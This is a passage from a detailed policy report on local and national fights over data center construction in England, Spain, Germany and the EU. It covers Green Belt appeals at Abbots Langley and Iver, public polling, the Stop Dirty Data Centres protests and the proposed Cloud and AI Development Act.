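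Taylor then weighed the benefits against the harm. Cloud companies group their data centers into clusters called availability zones and balance the load between them, so capacity far away can't simply replace capacity in one zone. The project would meet about a third of the need in the Hemel Hempstead zone, and she found too few suitable alternative sites. She gave "significant" weight to the need, the lack of alternatives, the investment and jobs, and the country park. Against the project, she gave significant weight to the damage to the landscape and "great" weight to the harm to the surroundings of a listed tithe barn and a listed farmhouse. Under national policy, any such harm gets great weight, though she thought this harm was near the low end of the scale.

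Taylor agreed with the council that the buildings would harm the openness of the Green Belt. But because the site was grey belt, the government's new policy meant she no longer had to give that harm substantial weight.

Stephen Giles-Medhurst, the leader of Three Rivers District Council, said in the council's *Council Leader responds to government’s decision over Abbots Langley data centre* (2025) that he was "deeply disappointed" and that the council had fought "tooth and nail". The council considered going to court but decided it had little hope of success, according to UK Property Forums' *No judicial review to fight giant data centre plan*. It saw no sign that the inspector or the minister had made a legal error, My News Mag reported. Greystoke promised more than £1 billion of investment, hundreds of well-paid local jobs and £12 million for education and training. Taylor had disregarded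 Greystoke's proposed local training fund, probably part of that £12 million, because it failed the legal tests for such payments.

Greystoke has outline permission, the English equivalent of the permission in principle that Shelborn sought in Edinburgh. It has until May 2028 to submit the detailed design and must start work within two years of the last approval, so construction could begin as late as 2030 or so. Three Rivers, the council that refused the data center, will judge its layout, landscaping and appearance. It can't reconsider whether to allow the data center, and Greystoke can appeal again if the council rejects the details.

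### Iver

Woodlands Park is a 52-hectare former landfill site in the Green Belt at Iver, also beside the M25. In October 2023 the previous Conservative government refused a plan to build up to 163,000 square meters of data center there in three buildings, largely because it would harm the Green Belt, according to the law firm CMS. Greystoke and a partner, Altrad UK, then sought permission for a smaller, 90 MW project. Buckinghamshire Council refused that too, and ministers recovered the appeal to decide it themselves.

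On 9 July 2025 Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, granted permission on Rayner's behalf (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited*, 2025). The government again classed the land as grey belt, and this time it gave no weight to Green Belt harm, according to Jones Day's *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts* (2025). It was the third large data center in the Green Belt that ministers had approved on appeal in seven months. The first, approved in December 2024, was also in Iver, at Court Lane (Francis Taylor Building, *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State*). Ministers have since approved a 107 MW data center in nearby Slough, and its developer announced in July 2026 that the six-week period for a legal challenge had passed (Tritax Big Box, *Planning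 consent secured for 107MW data centre*).

Foxglove, which also campaigns against the Scottish projects, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the Woodlands Park decision in the High Court. They argued that ministers should have required an environmental impact assessment (EIA) and hadn't properly considered the data center's energy use. A large project needs an EIA if it is likely to affect the environment significantly. Developers can often avoid one by promising to reduce those effects, but that is a poor reason to skip the assessment if the promise isn't binding.

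The government conceded on 19 January 2026, three days before a court hearing. It wrote to the campaigners that the court should quash the permission, and admitted a "serious logical error", according to *Government admits to "serious error" as permission granted for legal case* (2026), a statement by the campaigners' solicitors, Leigh Day. Global Action Plan's *UK Government admits it was wrong to approve data centre* reports that the government's lawyers accepted that ministers had done nothing to hold Greystoke or a future operator to their climate commitments. Ministers had apparently waived the EIA because of measures that they then failed to secure.

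Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* linked the concession to a recent Supreme Court ruling in *CG Fry*, a housing case. That ruling limits how far a planning authority can cut back what an outline permission already allows, which probably made it harder for ministers to argue that the safeguards could come later.

Greystoke kept fighting, so the court let the case go ahead. The law firm Gowling WLG thought the court would probably quash the permission by consent, and its *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* called the government's concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn". According to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026), Greystoke accepted in April that its environmental measures must be made binding through a contract with the council.

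It is unclear whether the court ever quashed the permission. Foxglove's announcement in April doesn't mention a quashing order or a new ministerial decision. In Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections*, the group's Oliver Hayes welcomed the renewable energy commitments but said that the community would still have to put up with Big Tech as a neighbor. The project most likely kept its permission, or will get it back, with enforceable conditions attached, which would be a modest win for residents who wanted no data center there at all.

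Foxglove calls the outcome a precedent. A concession doesn't bind later courts the way a judgment would, but it may still change what developers do. Gowling WLG told its clients that proper environmental assessment and legally secured mitigation are now "non‑negotiable" for large, sensitive projects.

### The national route

A developer can now bypass the council altogether. England has a separate system for "nationally significant infrastructure projects", such as large power stations. The Planning Inspectorate examines these projects and the relevant Secretary of State decides them, so the council can give its views but has no vote. On 8 January 2026 the government added data centers to a list of business projects that can use this system, according to TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year* (2026). It works in stages:

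1. The developer asks the Secretary of State to treat the project as nationally significant.
2. If the Secretary of State agrees, she or he issues a "section 35 direction", named after a section of the Planning Act 2008.
3. The developer prepares a full application, and inspectors examine it.
4. The Secretary of State grants or refuses consent.

The route is voluntary, and a direction isn't permission to build. The first request came quickly, on 21 January 2026, when Slough Holdings applied for a direction for a campus on another Buckinghamshire landfill site, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Section 35 Direction Wapseys Wood*. The county's council had twice refused Woodlands Park, so developers there have reason to prefer that ministers decide.

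By July, ministers had directed three data center projects into the national consent system, according to the planning consultancy Lichfields. Two of them included power plants large enough to need national consent anyway, so a single application made sense. Ministers accepted the third on its own merits, citing its size, economic impact and effects across council boundaries. The ministry published another direction, for a campus in Norfolk, on 4 December (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)).

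A national policy statement will set out what inspectors and ministers must consider when they assess these projects. It is late, and campaigners complained in mid-2026 that the government had promised it soon after the new route opened. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) appeared on 28 October, and the public has until 8 January 2027 to comment.

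A committee of MPs is also examining the draft. Its questions, listed in UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), cover a proposed 100 MW threshold, protection for the Green Belt and the combined effects of several data centers in one area. The 90 MW project at Iver would fall just below that threshold. The committee will hold its first hearing on 7 December and expects to ask about the draft's presumption in favor of consent, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Under that presumption, opponents would have to show why a project should be refused, whereas the very special circumstances rule requires the developer to justify it.

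### Who should decide?

The government's case for deciding nationally starts from an expected shortage of data center capacity. The UK has about 2 gigawatts and will need around 6 by 2030, according to government estimates in a House of Commons Library briefing (2026). In the Abbots Langley decision, Taylor accepted that if England doesn't provide enough sites, investment could go to established markets abroad.

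Local councils also have little reason to weigh benefits that go to people elsewhere. The same briefing cites a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in Northumberland, which should create 400 permanent jobs on site. A council that considers only its own residents could sensibly refuse such a project even if the country as a whole would gain from it, and if every council did the same, the data centers would not be built.

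Residents and campaigners reply that the government is rushing and that its estimate of need deserves more scrutiny. In Computer Weekly's *The great datacentre backlash* (2026), Owen Espley of Global Action Plan worries that the rush makes it tempting for countries to weaken "the scrutiny and democratic participation of local people". Leigh Tugwood, co-chair of the Iver Heath Residents' Association, wants a moratorium until the planning system catches up. The countryside charity CPRE also asks for a pause in *What are data centres, and why are we asking for a pause* (2026).

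In February 2026 Foxglove and five other groups wrote to the technology secretary about the policy statement (Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026)). They asked the government to require an environmental impact assessment for every data center, and to make developers prove that their projects wouldn't raise the UK's total emissions or worsen local water shortages. The emissions test would be very hard for any large data center to pass while the grid still burns gas.

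The Iver case supports the campaigners' complaint about scrutiny. An inspector held a public inquiry and ministers reviewed the inspector's report, but the error came out only because two campaign groups sued. The Abbots Langley case supports the complaint less, because the inspector there spent six days on the evidence, including the evidence of need, far longer than a council committee usually gives one application.

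In October 2026, amid growing local opposition, the government published a Data Centre Covenant. Developers who meet its tests on environmental standards and local benefits can get help connecting to the grid faster. The covenant is voluntary, so its value to residents depends on whether anyone writes the promises into binding agreements, which was the issue in Iver.

Councils don't always side with residents, either. In North Ockendon, a village on the eastern edge of London, the company Digital Reef wants to build a 600 MW campus in the Green Belt. It could cover up to 400,000 square meters, almost five times the floor space at Abbots Langley. The London Borough of Havering is working in partnership with the developer, according to *Green Belt at Risk* (2026), in which the Environmental Law Foundation, a charity, describes its work for the residents' group.

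Havering proposes to use a local development order, which grants planning permission in advance for a described type of development. The council consulted on a draft in March and April 2026, and its planning committee will decide whether to adopt the order (Havering Council's *Havering Local Planning Authority to seek approval for consultation on proposed LDO* (2026)). In *Your questions about the East Havering Datacentre Campus*, the council stresses that its planning authority must act independently of the staff who promote regeneration. Residents were still fighting the plan in mid-2026. They told Computer Weekly that the label "anti-datacentre campaigners" was condescending, and called the project "highly speculative and non-viable". Opponents in this case might welcome a minister taking over the decision.

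### Recording a refusal that someone later reverses

A tally like Bryce's could handle Abbots Langley in two simple ways, and both mislead. If he deletes the entry, he loses good evidence that a council and many residents opposed the project. If he leaves it unchanged, readers will think the project is dead. Woodlands Park is harder still, because its status has changed so often:

| Date | Event | Status of the project |
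|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Secretary of State refuses the larger plan | Stopped |
| 2024 | Council refuses the smaller plan | Stopped, pending appeal |
| July 2025 | Ministers approve the smaller plan | Permitted |
| January 2026 | Government agrees that the court should quash the permission | In doubt |
| April 2026 | Developer accepts binding environmental measures | Probably going ahead |

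Woodlands Park seemed about to lose its permission when Bryce launched the European list in February 2026, but two months later that no longer seemed likely.

The best solution is probably one entry per site, with the date of each decision, who made it, the current status and when someone last checked. The compiler could then publish both the number of sites that an authority has ever refused, as a rough measure of opposition, and the number that remain stopped, as a measure of what that opposition has achieved. Abbots Langley belongs only in the first total, and Woodlands Park probably does too.

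Keeping the totals apart would also make it easier to compare years. Ministers took ten months to decide the Abbots Langley appeal after recovering it. Many refusals from 2026 are therefore too recent to have been reversed, so a count of stopped projects will make the latest year look worse for developers than it eventually turns out to be.

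## Why people object, and what the cases share

European opponents of data centers complain most about water, electricity and land, and authorities that refuse or limit projects usually cite similar concerns. Many people also distrust Big Tech, but this comes up more often at protests than in planning decisions. Campaigners, industry figures and Bryce disagree about which motives matter most.

### The cases side by side

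| Case | Who decided | Stated ground | Who led the opposition | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groß-Gerau | Town council | None required; councillors spoke of tax, heat, appearance and trust | Five groups on the council | Yes |
| Edinburgh | City council | Not a "green" data center | Environmental campaigners | Ministers will decide |
| Dublin grid halt | Energy regulator | Risk of blackouts | The grid company | Until December 2025, when conditions replaced it |
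| Danish queue | Parliament | Too little grid capacity | Politicians | Yes; a review starts in 2027 |
| Zeewolde | Senate, by blocking a land sale | No national plan for data centers | A residents' association | Yes; Meta withdrew |
| Abbots Langley | District council | Harm to the Green Belt and landscape | The council | No; a minister overruled it |
| Woodlands Park, Iver | A minister in 2023, then the council | Mainly the Green Belt, in 2023 | Residents and two campaign groups | Probably not |

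The stated grounds depend heavily on national law. A council that refuses a planning application has to give reasons it can defend on appeal, and dislike of AI or of American companies isn't one of them. English councillors therefore argued about the Green Belt, and councillors in Edinburgh about the word "green", even if they had other concerns. Groß-Gerau's council and the Danish parliament had more freedom, and politicians in both places spoke openly against very large companies or US tech giants. The official reasons probably understate how much people distrust Big Tech.

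Most of the decisions that lasted were ones the developer had little chance to appeal. Vantage needed a new land-use plan in Groß-Gerau and Meta needed public land at Zeewolde, and no authority was obliged to provide either. All three British councils in the table refused ordinary planning applications, and ministers took over the decision each time. The refusal of Equinix's project in Clondalkin, Dublin, is an exception because it survived an appeal, according to STL Partners' *Public perception and data centre delays*.

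The strength of the local campaign seems to matter less. Zeewolde's council backed Meta even though residents were well organized, and the Dublin halt began with a warning from engineers.

### Water, power and land

Campaigners say people are defending resources that a data center would take from them. STL Partners, a consultancy, gives several examples. In Hamar, Norway, people protested because TikTok's data center had taken up grid capacity that a defense factory needed to expand. In Aragón, Spain, farmers and environmental groups objected to Amazon's data centers during a drought. Microsoft dropped an expansion in Staffanstorp, Sweden, after complaints about additional diesel generators.

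STL reviewed 50 cases in Europe and the US in which public opposition contributed to a delay or cancellation. The most common issues were the loss of rural land (22 percent), water (22 percent) and strain on the power grid (21 percent). Generator noise came next at 10 percent, followed by carbon dioxide emissions at 9 percent, and visual impact and nitrogen emissions at 5 percent each.

These percentages are probably shares of all the objections that STL recorded. They can't be shares of the 50 projects, because each project would count for 2 percent and every figure would be an even number, but not all of them are. Many projects faced several objections at once. If the average project drew two, water's 22 percent of objections would mean that it came up in 44 percent of projects.

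The review supports the campaigners' explanation, since land, water and power account for 65 percent of the total. But STL has no category for distrust of the company, secrecy or dislike of AI. Those motives could only fall in the 6 percent it leaves unexplained, so the review can't show that they are rare. STL also sells advice to developers, and its categories are mostly problems that engineering or better public meetings could help with.

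### What the polls asked

Seven campaign groups paid for the best-known European poll on data centers and published the results in October 2025, in Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts*. The polling company Savanta surveyed 5,032 adults, about 1,000 each in Germany, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and the UK. The sponsors included Friends of the Earth Ireland, Global Action Plan, the Green Web Foundation and the Spanish group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud dries my river"). People from all four helped organize the protests of November 2026.

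Most respondents were worried about water, with 69 percent concerned about their own supply and 75 percent about local ecosystems. Seventy-two percent supported allowing new data centers only if new renewable power plants supply them, and 83 percent thought data centers should pay more than households toward investment in the grid.

The wording probably raised some of these numbers. One set of questions asked people to think about "new and bigger data centres over the next 10 years" and agree or disagree with a series of statements. People tend to agree with statements in surveys. They didn't agree with everything here, though, since 64 percent disagreed with allowing data centers that run on fossil fuels. Savanta also asked which of nine sectors should get energy first in a shortage. Only 4 percent chose data centers, but the alternatives included healthcare, housing and food.

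The 72 percent result is evidence of support for strict conditions more than for a ban, because people who want data centers to bring new renewable power accept that some will be built.

In a newer poll that dealt more directly with expansion, YouGov surveyed 8,694 adults in France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the UK between 11 and 18 November 2026, just after the protests. People vs Big Tech, a coalition of more than 170 civil society groups, commissioned the poll and published the results in *Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026). In Ireland, 68 percent opposed official plans to triple the number of data centers, as did 64 percent in the UK and 55 percent in France. Opponents also outnumbered supporters in Spain, Italy and Poland, while Germans were evenly split.

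In response to YouGov's other questions, between 69 and 91 percent of people in each country wanted strict environmental limits, and between 60 and 80 percent wanted limits on Big Tech companies owning data centers, so concern about the environment is somewhat more common. Between 74 and 87 percent thought local communities should get a vote on whether a data center is built. The headline result is that at least 74 percent of those who ranked homes, local industry and data centers for grid connections put data centers last. This is the least informative result, because few people would put a data center ahead of someone's home.

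Neither sponsor's summary includes a question about living near a data center. In the US, a September 2026 Pew survey found that 6 in 10 people were uncomfortable with having one nearby (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Without the same question in Europe, the polls can't show whether Europeans are as hostile as Americans.

### Meta at Talavera de la Reina

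Meta plans a 191-hectare data center campus in Talavera de la Reina, a city in central Spain. The regional government of Castilla-La Mancha declared the project to be of regional interest on 7 June 2022 (Consejo Consultivo de Castilla-La Mancha, 2024). It used a procedure in which the region's approval of a project also changes the city's land-use rules, so opponents couldn't stop the campus by winning over the city council, the way opponents did in Groß-Gerau.

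The design changed before the region's environmental authority approved it in March 2024. According to the decision (Dirección General de Calidad Ambiental, 2024), the second version needed 58 percent less water than the first, and the third cut the remaining demand by another 80 percent, for a total reduction of about 92 percent. Most of the second cut came from dry cooling, which uses air to carry away heat without evaporating water. Dry cooling usually needs more electricity in hot weather, so Meta's water savings came with some increase in power demand.

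The data center would now use 40,600 cubic meters of water a year, only 600 of them for cooling. Roads, public buildings and a riverside park on the same site could need another 470,900. A critic who quotes the total for the whole site and a company that quotes the data center alone would both be using official figures, but the critic's figure would be more than 12 times as high.

STL Partners presents Talavera as a dispute over water. It reports sustained opposition to withdrawals from the Tagus, and says Meta got approval only after promising to use less water, recycle it and pay for local water restoration. The formal record gives this account less support. During the public consultation, 34 individuals and a livestock company filed objections, and the environmental authority noted their fear that high-voltage power lines cause cancer and other diseases. The local news site toledodiario.es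 blamed administrative steps for delaying construction, which was due to start by the end of 2023. Public criticism may well have pushed Meta toward dry cooling, but the Tagus river authority also reviewed the plans and could have prompted the change by itself.

The approval requires Meta's subsidiary to file monitoring reports monthly during construction and yearly when no construction is under way, according to the regional government, the Junta de Castilla-La Mancha (2026).

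By then local politicians were competing to help the project. The region finished re-dividing the land on 11 August 2026, according to Europa Press' *C-LM aprueba definitivamente la reparcelación del PSI del futuro campus* (2026). Two weeks later it cleared Meta to start construction procedures and promised 250 direct jobs, according to elDiario.es' *Meta ya tiene el visto bueno del Gobierno de Page* (2026). The next day the mayor said the city would be faster than the region, according to elDiario.es' *El alcalde de Talavera echa leña política al futuro 'data center'* (2026).

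The main threat to the project now comes from the national government. In September the region complained that a draft decree on data centers put the project at risk, partly because its water and efficiency standards ignored Spain's climate (Bachiller, 2026, *Diez pegas de Castilla-La Mancha al decreto de centros de datos*). But preparations have continued. On 4 December, *Comienza el proceso de expropiaciones en Talavera de la Reina* (Bachiller, 2026) reported that the region had summoned the owners of farmland it plans to expropriate for power lines and access roads.

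Talavera doesn't belong in a list of rejections, yet a 92 percent cut in water use is a larger concession than most opponents get.

### Distrust of Big Tech

Bryce thinks the opposition is mainly cultural. The first of the ten reasons he listed in May 2026 is a revolt against the "lanyard class", a British term for the professional and managerial elite. The second is that people can't fight Big Tech online, so they fight it at the zoning board. He considers the opposition "exactly like" the resistance to wind and solar projects, because people of different classes and parties unite when they see a threat to their way of life, their property values and their views.

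Most of his evidence is American, such as a 2025 Gallup poll in which 30 percent of respondents had very little confidence in big technology companies. For Britain, he cited the Reform party's success in local elections, but that success could have many other causes.

The European evidence supports him on distrust. In Groß-Gerau, the pro-business FDP voted with the Left. At a Berlin rally in November 2026, protest spokesperson Caro Weber said that nobody outside knows whether a data center is producing deepfakes or running weapons. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) reports that she wanted to make the companies "a bit frightened".

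The comparison with wind and solar works less well in Europe. The campaigners mostly want more renewable energy, as did 76 percent of respondents in the Savanta poll when asked how to power new data centers. WeMove Europe's *Run EU data centres on 100% renewables!* (2026), a petition to the EU institutions, demands that new data centers run entirely on new, local renewable power. An opponent of wind farms would be unlikely to sign it. The campaign's leaders also include NGO directors and university researchers, who are closer to the lanyard class than to its opponents.

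Bryce may be more accurate about rural residents. Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río spent four years visiting very small places in Spain, where people were also worried about mining and the energy projects that accompany data centers. In *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026), she said that people in the cities talked more about AI and that her group brought the two conversations together.

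### Secrecy and misinformation

Some people in the industry put part of the blame on developers. Rose Weinschenk of Uptime Institute told Computer Weekly that communities were initially open to data centers but lost trust. Many felt they had no reliable way to give feedback, and some objected to companies that used shell entities to hide their identity.

Zeewolde's secret talks with Meta fit this description. In Berlin, a passerby at the November rally hadn't known there was a data center on the street. An urban researcher who joined the protest told Turki it had been hard to find out anything about the industry. The operator had canceled an open day planned for that afternoon, citing security.

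But openness doesn't remove opposition. Groß-Gerau's councillors had a detailed appraisal and Abbots Langley had a public inquiry, but opponents in both places still objected to the data center and its location. Secrecy probably makes people angrier and more suspicious of a project they would have disliked anyway.

Industry figures also complain that campaigners spread false information. Weinschenk called this "the great meme-ification of datacentre facts". Donald Campbell of Foxglove replied that developers have "a bit of a nerve" to say so, since they and the UK government are mainly responsible for the lack of good information. Carl Walker of the engineering consultancy Hoare Lea thinks that most local campaigners are well informed, but that the wider public doesn't understand data centers because nobody explains them.

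Campaigners sometimes exaggerate. Global Action Plan's *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres* says that data centers in the UK have requested 50 gigawatts of grid connections, 5 more than the country's peak winter demand. It then refers to "this scale of data centre construction", although most of the projects behind those requests will probably never be built. *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026) says that housing and 50 schools in the Netherlands couldn't be built because a data center got priority access to the grid. In fact, the grid shortage only threatened those plans, and Microsoft's developer had an early contract rather than priority.

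Supporters of data centers exaggerate too, as the Irish government did in its report on jobs. Misinformation can't explain the main decisions, because Dublin's grid was close to its limits and the UK government admitted an error in the Iver case.

General hostility to AI explains the protests better than it explains the refusals. A town that dislikes a building's height might accept a lower one, but changing the design wouldn't resolve an objection to AI-powered weapons.

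### Stop Dirty Data Centres

Groups with different complaints joined Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition that held Europe's first coordinated protests against data centers on 6 and 7 November 2026. The day before the protests began, its coordinator, Owen Espley of Global Action Plan, told Jahangir that 103 organizations had joined and were planning 85 actions. The protests took place in 15 countries, including at least nine capitals according to *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026).

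The coalition's website, Stop Dirty Data Centres (2026), lists noise, water, housing and energy bills among its grievances. It also lists many that a planning committee could not consider, including job losses from AI, self-harm linked to chatbots, surveillance, military use and mining for minerals. A broad list helps to recruit groups that would otherwise have little in common. It also makes the campaign harder to satisfy, because a government that solved the water and power problems would meet only some of its demands.

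The Dublin march and the Amsterdam occupation drew many more people than the small Berlin rally, whose organizers believed it was the city's first protest against data centers and AI. "We are just starting here in Berlin", Weber told Turki. Turki also reported that the US movement held around 140 protests in 42 states in July. By that measure, organized protest in Europe was still behind that in the US, though it was clearly growing.

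### The case for a moratorium, and the replies

The coalition wants an immediate moratorium on large data centers at the local, national and European levels. Thorne and colleagues argue that the European Commission hasn't shown why Europe needs to triple its data center capacity. They cite evidence that many existing data centers are underused, and expect new ones to serve mainly American cloud companies. Data centers also compete with other users for power. Thorne and colleagues write that the growth of data centers in Marseille has halted plans to electrify the port and its ferries. They want a pause until the Commission shows how much capacity Europe needs, who would benefit, and how it would protect households and the climate.

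The argument about evidence is reasonable, since a government that asks people to accept higher bills or a worse view should be able to explain why. Low use is weaker evidence, because operators keep spare capacity for failures and growth.

One reply to the objectors is that companies would build elsewhere. Europeans would keep using AI and cloud services, perhaps run on dirtier grids abroad, and Europe would lose the tax revenue. Thorne and colleagues would answer that American companies would control most of the new capacity anyway. That is a good answer to the claim that more data centers would make Europe independent, but it doesn't address the lost tax revenue or the emissions abroad.

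A moratorium might also do less than campaigners hope. During the Dublin halt, companies with old contracts kept growing, and any halt on new approvals gives such companies an advantage over newcomers. The coalition's website calls for a pause in construction, which would also affect projects that already have permits. Governments might then have to pay compensation, as a Dutch minister warned in the case of Microsoft's towers.

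The best argument against a moratorium is that conditions on new data centers can address the harm more precisely. A moratorium stops a campus that pays for its own wind farms as well as one that burns gas. Ireland's new rules are meant to distinguish between the two, and the Savanta poll suggests that most people would accept that approach.

But conditions only work if someone can check and enforce them, as the Iver case showed. Thorne and colleagues complain that the EU treats data about individual data centers as confidential, so outsiders can't check. A short pause makes more sense where such conditions don't exist yet. Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under more selective conditions, and Amsterdam used its one-year halt to write a policy. Both halts ended once the rules were ready. The European campaign wants its pause to last until people "have democratically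 decided" what they need, but it doesn't say how to tell when that has happened.

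## How the EU and national governments try to speed up building

While campaigners call for a moratorium, the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. In June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have governments set up zones where developers get permits faster. The Act isn't law yet, but France, Spain and Portugal already have their own fast tracks. The EU keeps the energy and water figures of individual data centers confidential, a rule that now faces a legal challenge.

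### What an acceleration zone is

Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), every EU country where companies are adding data center capacity would have to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. When choosing the land, the government would have to consider grid capacity, network connections, environmental impact, whether anyone nearby could use the waste heat, and a preference for brownfield sites (previously developed land).

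The faster permits would work in four steps:

1. The government designates a zone and analyzes how much energy it will need, so that grid companies can plan for it.
2. Public authorities carry out the planning procedures and environmental assessments for the whole zone.
3. They issue a "baseline permit" covering the consents that data centers in the zone commonly need.
4. Each developer applies only for what the baseline permit leaves out, such as permits for a particular installation. The authorities have at most 12 months to decide once they have a complete application.

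Outside the zones, the goal is less strict: by 2030, operators should be able to get all their permits in under 18 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The firm also gives 2030 as the date for tripling capacity, but five to seven years from June 2026 would end between June 2031 and June 2033.

Data centers in an acceleration zone would also count as strategic projects under a separate proposed regulation, which offers faster environmental assessments. If a country's law gives special status to projects of national significance, they would get the highest status available. The Commission justifies this treatment partly by arguing that data centers help the climate, for example by providing the computing for smarter grids. Data centers in a zone would get favored treatment because of their location, whereas a developer in Edinburgh had to persuade councillors that its data center was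 green and failed. Governments could still set sustainability requirements in the zones, using a common list of indicators, but the articles on the zones contain no minimum standard.

The baseline permit wouldn't include the grid connection, so a 12-month limit on building permits wouldn't help projects that are waiting for power, as in Dublin and Denmark. To address this, the Commission would require grid companies to include each zone's expected demand in their planning, and governments to prevent speculative reservations of capacity. Both measures seem sensible, but new power lines would still take years to build.

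### What a town could still refuse

The 12-month limit is a deadline for a decision, which could be a rejection. The articles on the zones contain no rule that a missed deadline counts as approval, although the separate regulation on environmental assessments could add one.

Towns would also keep some control over land-use plans. The authorities that draw up these plans would only have to "consider including" provisions for data centers, which is a weaker duty than Euronews (2026) implied when it described the zones as "integrated into local urban and district plans". However, a national government would only have to involve local authorities when it chose a zone, not get their consent.

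A council's power to refuse data centers would therefore depend mostly on national law. Groß-Gerau stopped Vantage by declining to start a land-use plan, and the Act wouldn't affect a vote like that unless the site lay in an acceleration zone. Even in a zone, the authorities would have to complete the planning procedures before issuing a baseline permit, and in Germany the town runs those procedures. The federal government would probably avoid the conflict by choosing places that want data centers. Each country needs only one zone to comply, and the Netherlands, for instance, could pick one of the two northern areas already exempt from its hyperscale ban. Unlike England's route for nationally significant projects, the Act doesn't by itself move the final decision to a minister.

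The bigger change for residents would be having to raise most of their objections while the authorities were assessing the zone, possibly before any company had proposed a building. At that stage they could not find out how tall it would be, how many diesel generators it would have or who would own it. By the time they knew, the baseline permit might have settled the main questions.

Each country would also have to set up an information point to help developers with their permits. Its tasks could include informing the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance" of the project. This is unlikely to reassure residents who already suspect that officials favor the developer.

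### Parliament and Council

The Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. On 11 November 2026, Parliament presented a report on it, and members argued that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own tech industry grow, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, still described the law as a proposal.

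Others are still working out their positions. *Public consultation on the European Commission proposal*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, is meant to gather evidence for the Irish government's response. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments in Brussels, is preparing an opinion under the Dutch member René Jansen, according to its notice *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. The opinion won't be binding, but it is the most obvious place for towns to object to the zones. Governments would have six months after the law took effect to designate a zone, so the first ones are unlikely before late 2027.

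### Fast tracks in France, Spain and Portugal

Some governments have acted without waiting for the EU. In France, the green industry law of October 2023 lets the government declare an industrial project of "major national interest". The state then issues the building permit instead of the mayor, and it can start the procedure for changing the local land-use plan. A bill to simplify economic life, introduced in 2024, was meant to open this status to large data centers. In February 2025 the government also presented 35 sites it considered ready for them.

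In Spain, regional governments have led the effort to speed up building, as Castilla-La Mancha did with Meta's campus in Talavera. Aragón halves the usual administrative deadlines for investments it declares of regional interest, and it has given Amazon's data centers this status.

Portugal gives selected investments the status of "potential national interest", which brings a coordinated procedure and shorter deadlines. The large data center campus at Sines has this status. The project also featured in the corruption investigation that led António Costa to resign as prime minister in November 2023, though he denied wrongdoing. When officials choose which projects get special treatment, people may suspect favoritism even if there was none. Zones with the same rules for every developer might raise less suspicion.

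The same countries are also adding environmental requirements for data centers, such as those in Spain's draft decree. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, governments must make data centers above 1 MW reuse their waste heat unless that is technically or economically unfeasible.

In late November the EU was preparing its latest plan, a voluntary agreement to speed up data center expansion, and a leaked draft contained no new binding green commitments, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). The agreement would have the same weakness as the developer's promises at Iver unless national authorities wrote it into permits.

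### The case for building more

The European Commission's main argument for the Act is that Europe depends on foreign cloud companies. In its memorandum, the Commission estimates that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Foreign governments could use their own laws to demand data from these companies, or a decision made abroad could interrupt a service that European hospitals or ministries rely on.

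The second argument is about competitiveness. The Commission writes that a shortage of data centers forces European businesses to rely on foreign companies' infrastructure for important work, and makes the EU less attractive to investors than regions with cheaper and more plentiful computing. Capacity is also concentrated in a few hubs, which raises costs and slows connections elsewhere. Spreading it out could appeal to people in Dublin or Frankfurt who think their region has enough data centers.

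The third argument is that permits are slow, and the industry agrees with the Commission on this. EUDCA, the European data center operators' association, welcomed the acceleration zones because it thinks they address one of the main barriers to building. It also suggested that governments set up expert taskforces to streamline permits.

The cases give this last argument mixed support. Getting all the permits for Microsoft's Amsterdam towers took more than five years, partly because the developer didn't apply for them all at once. But Groß-Gerau's council considered the project there and didn't want it, so a deadline would only have produced the refusal sooner.

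### The case against

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, twice rejected the one for this Act (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026). In its first opinion, the board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible" and asked for a better analysis of why Europe has too little cloud capacity. In the second, it found that the benefits still appeared overestimated and that the results depended on assumptions the Commission admitted were arbitrary.

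A second rejection is normally final, but the department in charge can seek political guidance on whether to continue. The department submitted a third version on 30 April 2026 and got a positive opinion eight days later. The Commission mentions only the positive opinion in the memorandum on the Act. Most of the board's detailed criticism was about the rules for "sovereign" cloud services, so it weakens the overall cost-benefit case more than the case for faster permits.

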